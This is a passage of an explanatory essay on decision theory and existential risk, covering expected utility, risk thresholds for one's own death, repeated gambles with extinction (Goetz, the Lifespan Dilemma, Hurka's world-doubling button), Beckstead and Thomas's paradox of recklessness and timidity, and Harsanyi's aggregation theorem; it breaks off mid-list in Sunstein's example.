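# Risking one life and risking everyone: expected utility, individual risk tolerance and existential gambles

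## The question: risking one life and risking everyone

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a standard method for working out when a person may reasonably risk death for some gain. People take such risks whenever they drive, have an operation or take a dangerous job. A government or a team of scientists can also take a risk that everyone will die. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the method still works when all of humanity is at stake.

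The disagreement arises even when the risk is very small. Risk analysts call a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, counted 18,000 deaths from accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes in England and Wales in 2008, among 54 million people, which comes to about one micromort per person per day. A general anaesthetic carries a risk of about ten micromorts. A three-in-a-million risk of death therefore equals about three days of the average risk from external causes, and few people would give up much to avoid it. Yet many people think the same risk to all of humanity is grave, even though each person's own chance of dying is the same. The physicist Arthur Compton was one of them, and reportedly made three in a million his limit for going ahead with the atomic bomb, in the version quoted in Today I Found Out's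 *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

### Expected utility

The standard method is to maximise expected utility. A person lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a number for how much they prefer it (its utility), multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it. If the same three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks them in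 the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another, as well as on the ranking.

Most decision theorists now use "utility" to mean a measure of preference, not money or pleasure. Daniel Bernoulli separated utility from money in 1738, arguing that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 but a pauper could not, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. Bentham and Mill used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. But people can prefer all sorts of things, so a parent who would die to save a child doesn't violate the theory.

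Bernoulli's point is also the usual explanation of caution. If a person's utility curve flattens as money increases, the second million adds less utility than the first, so the person prefers a sure million to an even chance of two million or nothing. Economists call this risk aversion, and for someone who maximises expected utility it consists entirely in the curvature.

Some philosophers think this leaves something out. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory, describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares a great deal about being sure of at least one. Expected utility theorists have to represent both drinkers as gaining less utility from the second cup than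 from the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule, risk-weighted expected utility, that distinguishes the two drinkers by letting a person give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them.

### The risk threshold

Suppose that a gamble can end in a win or a loss, and that the alternative is to carry on as now. Let p be the probability of losing. The gamble is worth taking as long as

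(1 − p) × U(win) + p × U(loss) ≥ U(now).

Solving for p gives the risk threshold, the highest probability of losing at which the gamble is still worth taking:

p* = (U(win) − U(now)) / (U(win) − U(loss)).

The numerator is what the person stands to gain, and the denominator is the gap between the worst outcome and the best.

If a person's life has a utility of 60 now and would have a utility of 100 after a win, and death has a utility of 0, the threshold risk of death is 40/100, or 40%. The person should accept the gamble at a 39% risk, where its expected utility is 61, and decline at 41%, where it is 59. The threshold is this high because a win would raise the person's utility by two-thirds. For a three-in-a-million risk, the same person would need a gain of only about 0.00018 on this scale. The threshold is lower for someone whose life is already going better. A person at 90 who would also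 reach 100 after a win should risk no more than 10%.

Health researchers use this formula in reverse. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (2025) describes the "standard gamble", in which a respondent compares a state of ill health with a gamble that either restores perfect health or causes immediate death. The probability of success at which the respondent is indifferent is the utility of the health state, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. If that probability is 0.6, the health state has a utility of 0.6 and the respondent's risk threshold is 40%.

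If a person's utilities come from their choices between gambles, then the 60 and the 40% express the same fact, and the formula adds no guidance about that particular gamble. It can add guidance if the utilities come from another source, such as the person's other choices or a judgement about how good the outcomes are. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, John Broome (2013) takes the second approach. He holds that people should maximise expected goodness, and that deciding how bad a disaster would be is a task for moral philosophy. Few past choices reveal the utility people assign to extinction, so that utility probably has to come mostly from a judgement about how bad extinction would be.

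Putting death at 0 is only a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double every number in the example and then add 500, life is at 620, life after a win at 700 and death at 500. The threshold is 80/200, still 40%. *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* shows algebraically that only the difference in utility between life and death affects how a person ranks life-and-death gambles. Relabelling also preserves the ratio between the gaps, so the drop from the person's present life to death is one and a half times the climb to the win, whether the numbers are 60 and 40 or 120 and 80. Death need not be the lowest point on the scale. Patients in the study *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* could mark a state of health as worse than death by saying that they would accept a treatment certain to kill them.

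### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose now that no life could be worth more than 100 to this person. With this upper bound on their utility, no prize can justify a risk of death above 40%. Adding money or years to a lesser prize would only bring its value closer to 100. Without an upper bound, a prize worth 1,000 would justify a 94% risk of death, and a prize worth a million would justify a 99.994% risk.

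The St. Petersburg paradox gives one reason to believe in such a bound. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays out $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. A flattening utility curve for money resolves this version. If the prizes are amounts of utility instead of money, that curve no longer helps, but an upper bound on utility does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other solutions, and some philosophers prefer to change the decision rule.

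In economic models, the bound on utility usually comes from the choice of one number, gamma (γ). Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), utility varies with c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption or sometimes years of life. When gamma is exactly 1, the logarithm of c replaces this expression. Gamma sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of the next unit by about gamma percent. The curve has an upper bound only when gamma is above 1.

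Two such curves fit the running example if we set present consumption (c) to 1 and the utility of death to 0. Utility can be 100 − 40/c when gamma is 2, or 60 + 40 × ln(c) when gamma is 1. Under both curves, present utility is 60 and a small raise is worth the same.

| Consumption after a win | Threshold, gamma = 2 | Threshold, gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the present level | 25% | 32% |
| 10 times | 37.5% | 61% |
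| 100 times | 39.8% | 75% |
| Without limit | approaches 40% | approaches 100% |

The curves barely differ over the range of everyday choices, so those choices are weak evidence about which curve is right for a very large prize.

Ronald Howard, who proposed the micromort, worked out a fuller case in a 1980 essay, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagined a black pill that pays the taker a sum of money and kills him instantly and painlessly with probability p. The taker is a 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year. His utility function has an upper bound of 0 and assigns −1 to immediate death and about −0.103 to his present prospects. The threshold formula then gives 10.3% as the risk above which no payment would persuade him to take the pill. That rules out Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one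 in six. He would accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk for $243, or $2.43 per micromort.

That price implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $2.43 million. VSL is economists' term for the money people accept per unit of small added risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. In Howard's model, the price per micromort stays about the same up to about a thousand micromorts. It rises quickly above a risk of roughly 1% and becomes infinite at 10.3%. Howard also assumed, for simplicity, that the man put no value on the estate he would leave. This leaves out his legacy, meaning whatever he values that would outlast him.

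A lower bound limits how bad a loss can be, so it keeps the threshold from falling to zero. If nothing could be worse than −300 in the running example, the person should accept a risk of up to 10% for the same prize, whatever the loss. With no lower bound, a sufficiently terrible loss would push the threshold arbitrarily close to zero. According to Broome, the economist Martin Weitzman assumes that the badness of a climate catastrophe has no bound. Broome thinks this is clearly false, since humans are a finite species on a finite planet. CRRA utility with gamma above 1 has an upper bound but no lower one, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Modellers who use it therefore have to choose a separate number for death or extinction.

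### One death, many deaths and extinction

An individual gamble risks one person's life, while a collective gamble risks everyone's at once. The two differ partly in how the deaths are distributed. Suppose eight billion people each face a three-in-a-million chance of death. If the risks are independent, about 24,000 people die, give or take a few hundred, and the rest of humanity survives. If everyone shares a single risk, there is a three-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 24,000 in both cases.

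One traditional defence of expected utility works only for large numbers of independent gambles. Their average result is very likely to be close to the expected value, so maximising expected utility gives good results in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that many important choices do not repeat and that their risks are often linked. A road-safety agency can still rely on the argument to some extent, because it deals with millions of separate journeys. The argument doesn't help with extinction, which can happen only once. Anyone who wants to apply expected utility to extinction has to defend the theory's axioms directly. Broome considers this the only sound justification for the theory in any case.

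Writers on the subject use "existential catastrophe" for extinction and for disasters of similar scale that leave survivors but permanently ruin their prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Because some people survive a collapse, the utility assigned to extinction cannot simply be used for collapse, or vice versa.

### How the transfer could fail

The reasoning behind the 40% might not carry over because the loss is larger. If the loss in the running example were −100 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 20%; at −3,900 it would be 1%. For the threshold to fall to three in a million with the same prize, the loss would have to be about 13 million below the win. Adding more people does not by itself lower the threshold. If eight billion people each stand to gain 40 or lose 60, both lines of the formula grow by the same factor and the threshold stays at 40%.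 For the threshold to fall, the loss has to include something that the gain does not match.

The obvious candidate is the people who would never exist. Broome estimates that the likely course of climate change will kill tens of millions of people, which is about equal to the expected deaths from a one-in-a-hundred chance of billions dying. He argues that if catastrophe dominates the calculation, it is probably because extinction would prevent tens of trillions of people from existing. Many people doubt that this is a loss. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist anyway.

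The transfer could also fail because people differ. Howard's 25-year-old has a threshold of 10.3% and the person in the running example has one of 40%. In individual gambles, each can act on their own threshold, but a shared risk has one level for everyone. Adding up utilities across a population also means comparing different people's scales, which is not needed to find one person's threshold. If utility is just a measure of preference, it is not clear what would make Alice's 10 equal to Bob's 10.

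Finally, the people who decide may not be the only ones who bear the risk, or may not bear it at all. In his essay in Howard and Matheson, Howard restricts his method to the person at risk or an agent whom that person has appointed, and he counts imposing a large enough risk on anyone else as assault. For moderate risks, he would allow the activity if whoever imposes the risk buys insurance that pays out when someone dies. At $2.43 per micromort, a three-in-a-million risk to the 25-year-old in his example comes to $7.29. That is below the $10 at which he suggests a court might forbid the activity, so he would require insurance. This remedy fails in a collective gamble because the insurer and the heirs would die along with the insured.

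## Thought experiments about repeated bets on survival

A person can use the risk threshold to decide whether to take a single gamble. But people and civilisations face one gamble after another, and anyone who keeps accepting risks just under the threshold will probably lose eventually. In 2009 Phil Goetz argued on an internet forum that intelligent life may end this way. He thought that if everyone maximises expected utility, people will keep taking gambles that carry a small risk of extinction, each for a good reason, until one of them causes it.

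### How small risks add up

Goetz began with the three-in-a-million chance that the atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought its builders had an easy decision, because they ran a much larger risk of dying in the war or living under a victorious enemy. Each of them stood to lose about 30 years of life whether the atmosphere burned or the enemy killed them. This leaves out anything they cared about beyond their own lives, such as their grandchildren. He then supposed that once a century someone takes a similar risk to win a conflict.

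If each bet carries an independent risk p of extinction, the chance of surviving n bets is (1 − p)^n, and the expected number of bets up to and including the fatal one is 1/p. If the risk is three in a million per century, the expected time to extinction is 333,333 centuries, or 33.3 million years. Goetz's figure of 33.8 million is slightly too high. The chance of extinction reaches 50% after about 23 million years.

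| Risk per bet | Survive 10 bets | Survive 100 bets | Survive 1,000 bets | Expected number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 99.997% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 333,333 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 10 |

Thirty-three million years is about a hundred times as long as our species has existed. Goetz reached a much shorter, more alarming timescale by supposing that technological change increases the number of dangerous choices made each year. If that number doubles every century, the same total is reached within about 1,800 years (he said 2,000). If it doubles every two years, the total is reached within about 47 years (he said 40), though he did not recommend that assumption. These timescales depend almost entirely on the assumed pace, and Goetz gave little evidence for one.

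Repetition doesn't make extinction certain if the risks shrink fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that. Humanity then has a 98% chance of surviving forever, because all the later risks together add only about another 1%. Goetz doubted that defensive technology could do this, since he knew of none with a failure rate below one in a million. That standard is too strict, because a defence that works two times out of three is enough to cut a risk of three in a million to one in a million. Still, this only triples the expected survival time. To survive indefinitely, humanity would have to keep reducing the risk.

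### Is it rational to accept them?

Goetz also argued that accepting such risks is rational. He wrote that a 1% improvement in a person's utility exactly balances a 1% chance of destroying the universe, and that anyone who maximises expected utility must accept a 0.999% risk for that improvement. If utility is 100 now, 101 after a win and 0 after a loss, the threshold formula gives a slightly lower limit of 1/101, or 0.990%. At a risk of 0.999%, expected utility is 99.991, so the person should decline.

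The error is tiny, and the general point still holds as long as destruction has a utility of 0. Goetz was also right that a 1% rise in utility differs from a 1% rise in pleasure, but this makes his examples of the gains less convincing. He mentioned better computer graphics and smaller music players, and someone who cares about their descendants would hardly think that a smaller music player makes everything they value 1% better.

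One of Goetz's readers objected that his agents never look beyond their next decision, but an agent who looks further ahead should still accept the bets. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 bets in advance, each offering a 1% rise in utility at a 0.9% risk of losing everything. Each bet multiplies expected utility by 1.01 × 0.991, or about 1.0009. The agent has about a 0.012% chance of surviving all 1,000. A surviving agent would have about 21,000 times the original utility, so the expected utility of the whole series is 2.5 times what the agent has now.

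### The card game

Goetz then used a card game to raise a problem for his own analysis. A powerful being offers a player an endless deck in which half the cards have a star, a tenth have a skull and the rest are blank. Drawing a star doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life, and drawing a skull kills them. The player can stop at any time.

If death has a utility of 0 and the player starts at 1, one draw has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4. Each further draw multiplies expected utility by 1.4.

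| Draws | Chance of being alive | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 59% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 29 |
| 20 | 12% | 837 |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 20 million |

Planning to draw 21 cards is better than planning to draw 20, and 22 is better still, so there is no best number of cards to draw. A player who therefore never stops will eventually draw a skull and get nothing. Goetz concluded that maximising expected utility might not be right.

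Utility may also have an upper bound. Suppose no life could be worth more than ten times the player's present life. The first three stars raise the player's utility from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, but the fourth raises it only to 10. At 8, another draw has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.2, so the player should still draw. At 10, the player has nothing left to win and stops.

Blank cards change nothing, so the chance of drawing a skull before the next star is always one in six. The chance of drawing four stars before any skull is (5/6)^4, or 48%, so the bound stops the game only after the player has taken a 52% chance of dying.

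Players are cautious when they start close to the bound. With this deck, a player should draw only while their utility is less than five-sixths of the way from death to the bound. The person in the running example, at 60 out of 100, should draw until the first star and accept a one-in-six chance of death. Howard's 25-year-old is already about 90% of the way to the bound, so he should not draw at all.

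### The Lifespan Dilemma

In the card game, the player may die at any draw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, published a version in 2009 in which the player makes all the trades before learning the result. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a short encyclopedia entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, traces the idea to an argument by Wei Dai and presents it as a consequence of unbounded utility.

A player starts with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, the player can exchange this for a 79.99992% chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The chance of survival falls by one part in a million, while the new lifespan is 10 raised to the power of the old one. Refusing seems foolish, but the same kind of offer is then made again and again. After about 2.3 billion trades, the player has a one in 10^1000 chance of an unimaginably long life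 and will otherwise die within the hour.

In Yudkowsky's story, the player then gladly pays a second penny to go back to the original 80%, and so has spent two pennies to end up where they started. The series of trades looked like a disaster even though each trade in it looked like an improvement. Yudkowsky said the dilemma confused him, and he didn't offer a solution.

Yudkowsky made the lifespans grow this fast to answer the obvious objection that an extra year matters less to someone who already has a great many. If utility rises with the logarithm of lifespan, the first trade still raises utility from 10^10 to 10^(10^10), in exchange for a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of getting the long life. For any utility function without an upper bound, he could choose lifespans that grow fast enough to make every trade worthwhile.

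With an upper bound on utility, the player eventually refuses. Oddly, though, if the utilities of two lifespans are both very close to the bound, the player would not pay even a penny to exchange an 80% chance of the shorter life for an 80% chance of the longer one. This holds however much longer the second life is, even though the trade adds no risk.

### Double or nothing with the world

The philosopher Thomas Hurka described a similar bet in which the whole world is the stake. The essay *Getting on a different train* traces it to an article he published in 1983. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of creating a second world and doubling total utility, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. If the present world is worth 1, pressing the button has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. A chance to double utility raises expected value whenever the risk of losing everything is below 50%,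 so a 49% risk is just low enough.

The gain in expected value is small compared with the risk. Ten presses raise expected value by 22% but leave only a one-in-840 chance that anything still exists. If anything does, there are 1,024 worlds.

The economist Tyler Cowen put this bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried had just agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, and he felt strongly that such a person should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He accepted the bet on the condition that the two Earths did not interact, because otherwise humanity might have settled the second one anyway and winning would not double the value. Cowen asked whether playing repeatedly would lead to nonexistence. "Not necessarily", Bankman-Fried answered,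 saying it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

That is true for any fixed number of rounds, though the chance is tiny even after ten. It is false for someone who never stops, because the chance of survival falls towards zero and there is no final round in which to enjoy the winnings.

Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding FTX's customers, as Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. At sentencing, the judge called him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth", a remark that Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, set beside his earlier exchange with Bankman-Fried. The fraud doesn't refute the reasoning about the button. The judge also pointed out that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use, which would have been true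 even if his bets had paid off.

Hurka himself doubted that a second world is worth as much as the first. His *Value and population size* (1983) defends the view that adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. Even a small reduction in the second world's value is enough to make the bet unfavorable, since the expected value of pressing the button falls below 1 if the second world is worth less than 96% of the first. Beckstead (2013) argues against views on which additional lives have diminishing value. A larger prize, such as five worlds or a thousand, could also make the bet attractive again unless the value of extra worlds has an upper bound.

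### Diminishing utility and smaller stakes

The same problem affects diminishing utility in general. As with the St. Petersburg paradox, a flattening utility curve can give a reason to refuse a particular series of prizes, but the person offering the bet can choose prizes that grow faster. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Alan Hájek also rejects the diminishing value of money as a solution to that paradox.

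The thought experiment *St. Petersburg Demon* helps show how much diminishing utility can explain. A demon is about to create a universe with ten happy people in it, and a traveller may throw three dice repeatedly. If all three land on six, a one-in-216 chance, the demon creates nothing. Any other result doubles the number of people. If value is proportional to the number of people, each throw nearly doubles the expected value, so the traveller should never stop.

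Suppose instead that each doubling of the population adds one unit of value, and that having no universe is worth zero, the same as a universe with one person. The traveller should now stop after 212 throws, when another doubling is no longer worth a one-in-216 chance of losing everything. A traveller who follows this plan still has a 63% chance of ending up with no universe. The demon can also restart the game by offering to square the population instead of doubling it, since squaring the population doubles its value.

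Gamblers can also avoid ruin by staking only part of what they have. The Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, gives the fraction of their wealth they should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the fraction is 2%. Over 10,000 such bets, a gambler who follows the rule typically ends up with about seven times their starting wealth and never goes broke, while one who stakes everything each time almost certainly goes broke within the first ten bets.

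The Kelly rule is good advice for someone who can choose the size of the bet, but the button, the skull and the ignition of the atmosphere don't allow that choice, because each puts everything at stake. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the rule rules out any all-or-nothing bet with any chance of losing. It would rule out a three-in-a-million risk for any prize, and if we applied it to our own lives, it would also rule out crossing a road.

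A civilisation might be able to make its stake divisible by settling other planets, so that one disaster destroys only part of it. If two settlements each face an independent 1% risk, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. Goetz doubted that the risks would be independent, because a disease could spread between planets and a weapon used on one could provoke retaliation on another. If both settlements share a single 1% risk, the chance of losing both is still 1%, the same as with one settlement.

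### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show that these difficulties arise for any theory that ranks risky options, not only for expected utility maximisation. In their example, a person on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

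Beckstead and Thomas define two properties that a theory might have.

- A reckless theory holds that, for any sure payoff and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is large enough that getting it with that probability is better than getting the sure payoff.
- A timid theory holds that there are payoffs and probabilities for which even a tiny percentage cut in the probability is too much, however large the payoff offered in return.

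The proof then takes four steps.

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then there is some small percentage cut in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for.
2. Start with a sure payoff and make one such trade after another. Each new gamble is better than the one before.
3. After enough trades, the probability of winning is below any level we care to name, because 0.999^n approaches zero.
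4. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff. The theory is therefore reckless.

A theory that is neither timid nor reckless has to give up transitivity. Yudkowsky's player gives it up by preferring each new trade to the last and then preferring the starting point to the final result, and so loses two pennies.

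Someone who maximises expected utility is reckless if utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. Buchak's risk-weighted rule leaves the same choice between recklessness and timidity. Suppose a very cautious agent squares the probability of a good outcome, so that a 51% chance counts for only 26%. The agent would refuse to press Hurka's button for two worlds but would press it for four. If utility has no upper bound, a large enough prize always makes up for the extra weight given to the loss.

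Some philosophers would prefer to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the answer then depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. One year of happy life can be a single certain outcome or a trillion slightly different ones, each too unlikely to count. They repair the idea by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end, but their version has the strange implication that a tiny benefit with a probability just above the cut-off is better than an enormous benefit with a probability just below it. Repeated risks are also a problem. If a civilisation ignores any risk below one in 100,000 and considers each century separately, it will ignore Goetz's three-in-a-million risk every time, even though that risk adds up to an even chance of extinction over 23 million years.

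*Getting on a different train* suggests that we should stop expecting a theory to rank every pair of options. Some goods might be too different to compare, so that no amount of one clearly outweighs the other. This view is reasonable for conflicts between, say, happiness and rights, but it seems less helpful for the devil's tickets, which differ only in the number of happy years and the chance of getting them. A theory that doesn't rank the tickets would probably still count as timid on Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because it doesn't rate the later ticket as better.

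### What recklessness costs

A reckless theory implies that you should accept the devil's final ticket. Beckstead and Thomas concede that our intuitions about such enormous numbers may be unreliable, so this alone might not be a decisive objection, but they add two others.

First, a reckless agent can face a gamble that is better than every one of its own possible results. For any payoff, recklessness implies that there is a second payoff so large that a one-in-two chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third so large that a one-in-four chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers each of these payoffs with the matching probability is better than any payoff on the list, so whatever the agent wins, they would rather give it back and play again. This generalizes the endless card game and conflicts with the plausible principle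 that a gamble cannot be better than something that is better than all of its possible results.

Second, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life is better than a guaranteed century, then the same chance of an endless life must be better too. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he found utilitarian calculation hardest to make sense of when it involved infinity, and that he knew of nobody with a satisfactory account of it.

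Some philosophers suggest that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas argue that on this approach, anyone who gives any credence to recklessness must act recklessly, because the enormous values in the reckless theory dominate the calculation.

### What timidity costs

Timid theories avoid these problems, but anyone who follows one has to turn down offers that look very good. Francis gives an everyday example in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper. A person walking to the shops might be killed by a car, but staying at home and running out of food would be unreasonably timid.

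Beckstead and Thomas construct a harder case with a raffle. A machine has a 10% chance of switching on, and if it does, it saves 1,000 lives. Engineers can modify it so that it saves 10,000 lives instead, except for a 1% chance that it malfunctions and saves 999. This is surely an improvement. They can modify it again so that it saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives if it works and none if it malfunctions. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. On a theory that is timid at this point, the final machine is no better than the original, so at least one of the modifications is not an improvement, even though each puts a single life at a small risk to save ten times as many lives.

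An upper bound on utility can also make people extremely cautious about ordinary coin flips. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the bound, and they must choose between two gambles. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. Under a bounded theory, they should choose the first to avoid risking an extra hour of misery, because the extra happy years add almost nothing to their utility. A lower bound can lead to too little caution. If the suffering of trillions is already close to the worst possible utility, a theory may imply that it is worth risking vastly more suffering on a coin flip so that one person can have an extra enjoyable day.

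The strangest problem with limiting how good the universe can be is that the value of doing good here then depends on how much good there is elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that we could greatly improve the lives of the billion or so people in extreme poverty. It would be absurd to call this trivial just because wonderful things had already happened in other galaxies. They also describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. Theories with an upper limit are meant to avoid favoring long shots, but such a theory may imply that the utopia should help a few people in the unlikely event that the past was terrible, instead of helping everyone in the almost certain event that it was good. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, so helping everyone adds almost nothing.

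A simple formula illustrates this for a collective gamble. Suppose the value of the universe is 100 × N/(N + 1), where N is the number of flourishing populations as large as humanity, so the upper bound is 100. If humanity is alone, the value is 50 now, 66.7 if humanity doubles and 0 if it dies out, so humanity should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction to double. If ten other populations live in a distant galaxy, the threshold rises to 46%, even though humans can't reach or affect them.

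A defender of the bound could say that this is correct, because extinction is less of a loss if other intelligent life carries on. That seems plausible, but the same formula also lowers the value of relieving poverty, and it is much less plausible that other intelligent life makes that relief less valuable.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this objection may have less force when a person considers only their own life. Happy years already lived are part of that life, so it isn't strange for them to affect how much further years are worth. A person might also become bored after enough time, though Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical about this. They think the corresponding claim is less plausible for saving lives or for the flourishing of a civilisation, where much more of a good thing seems much better.

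An upper bound on utility is therefore easier to defend for one person than for humanity. Removing the bound for humanity would not in itself make us more careful, because both the future that extinction would destroy and the prize for risking it could then be worth far more. A large enough prize would justify almost any risk of extinction.

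## Theorems on combining individual attitudes to risk

Even if a bound on utility suits one person better than humanity, the right attitude to a shared risk presumably depends partly on people's attitudes to their own risks. If eight billion people would each accept a 39% chance of death for some prize, perhaps they should also accept a 39% chance of dying together for it. A theorem from 1955 supports this conclusion, so anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the theorem's premises or find something that the utilities leave out.

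### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises.

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. A social planner, meaning an imagined decision-maker who ranks options for the whole society, also ranks gambles by expected utility and uses the same probabilities.
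3. The planner respects ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option with higher expected utility for every person is better overall. If every person's expected utility is the same under two options, the planner treats them as equally good.

It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

Two people, Ann and Bob, are enough to show why. Let W(a, b) be the planner's utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b. A coin toss gives Ann 100 and Bob 0 on heads, and Ann 0 and Bob 100 on tails. Each has an expected utility of 50, just as they would if both had 50 for certain, so ex ante Pareto makes the toss and the certainty equally good. Because the planner also maximises expected utility,

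W(50, 50) = ½ × W(100, 0) + ½ × W(0, 100).

The same reasoning works for any two outcomes and any probabilities. The planner's utility for an average of two outcomes must equal the average of the planner's utilities for them, which is possible only if W has no curvature. So W is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, plus a constant that never affects a choice. If the planner is also impartial between Ann and Bob, the weights are equal.

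The planner can still be risk-averse, because people's caution about their own lives is in the curvature of their utility functions, and summing those functions preserves it. A planner acting for a million copies of Howard's 25-year-old should refuse any shared risk of death above 10.3%, whatever the payment. The premises only prevent the planner from adding more caution.

### From each person's threshold to everyone's

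Suppose, as in the running example, that everyone has a utility of 60 now, 100 after a win and 0 if they die. A shared gamble raises everyone's expected utility if the risk is below 40% and lowers it if the risk is above 40%, so by ex ante Pareto the collective threshold is also 40%. This result doesn't require adding up utilities or comparing one person's scale with another's.

We need to assume that dying with everyone else is no worse for a person than dying alone. Someone who cares about what will outlast them would probably give dying with everyone a lower utility. Their threshold for the collective gamble would then fall, and the theorem would apply to the lower threshold.

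People also differ in how well their lives are going. Suppose half the population is at 60 and the other half at 90, and everyone would reach 100 after a win. The average gain is (40 + 10)/2 = 25 and the gap between winning and losing is 100, so the collective threshold is 25%. The better-off half would refuse any risk above 10% if the choice were theirs. At a risk of 20%, everyone's expected utility is 80, so the worse-off half gains 20 and the better-off half loses 10, and the planner should accept.

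Ex ante Pareto does not settle the choice between 10% and 40%, where the gamble is better for some people and worse for others, so the answer depends on the weights. If each unit of utility counts double for the better-off half, the threshold falls from 25% to 20%. Other weights can put it anywhere between 10% and 40%. Harsanyi's premises guarantee that some set of weights exists, but choosing them requires judging how to compare one person's utility with another's.

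### One in ten die, or a one-in-ten chance that all die

A planner who adds up utilities is indifferent between a disaster that kills one person in ten and a disaster with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. If each person has a utility of 60 and death counts as 0, the certain loss of a tenth of the population leaves an average utility of 0.9 × 60 = 54. A 10% chance that everyone dies also gives an expected average of 54.

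Population size does not affect this comparison. It also cancels out of the condition for taking a risk of extinction in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economic model of growth from artificial intelligence.

Many people find the equivalence hard to accept. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares three environmental problems:

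- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die;
- an even chance that 400 people will die;
- the certain death of 200 people.

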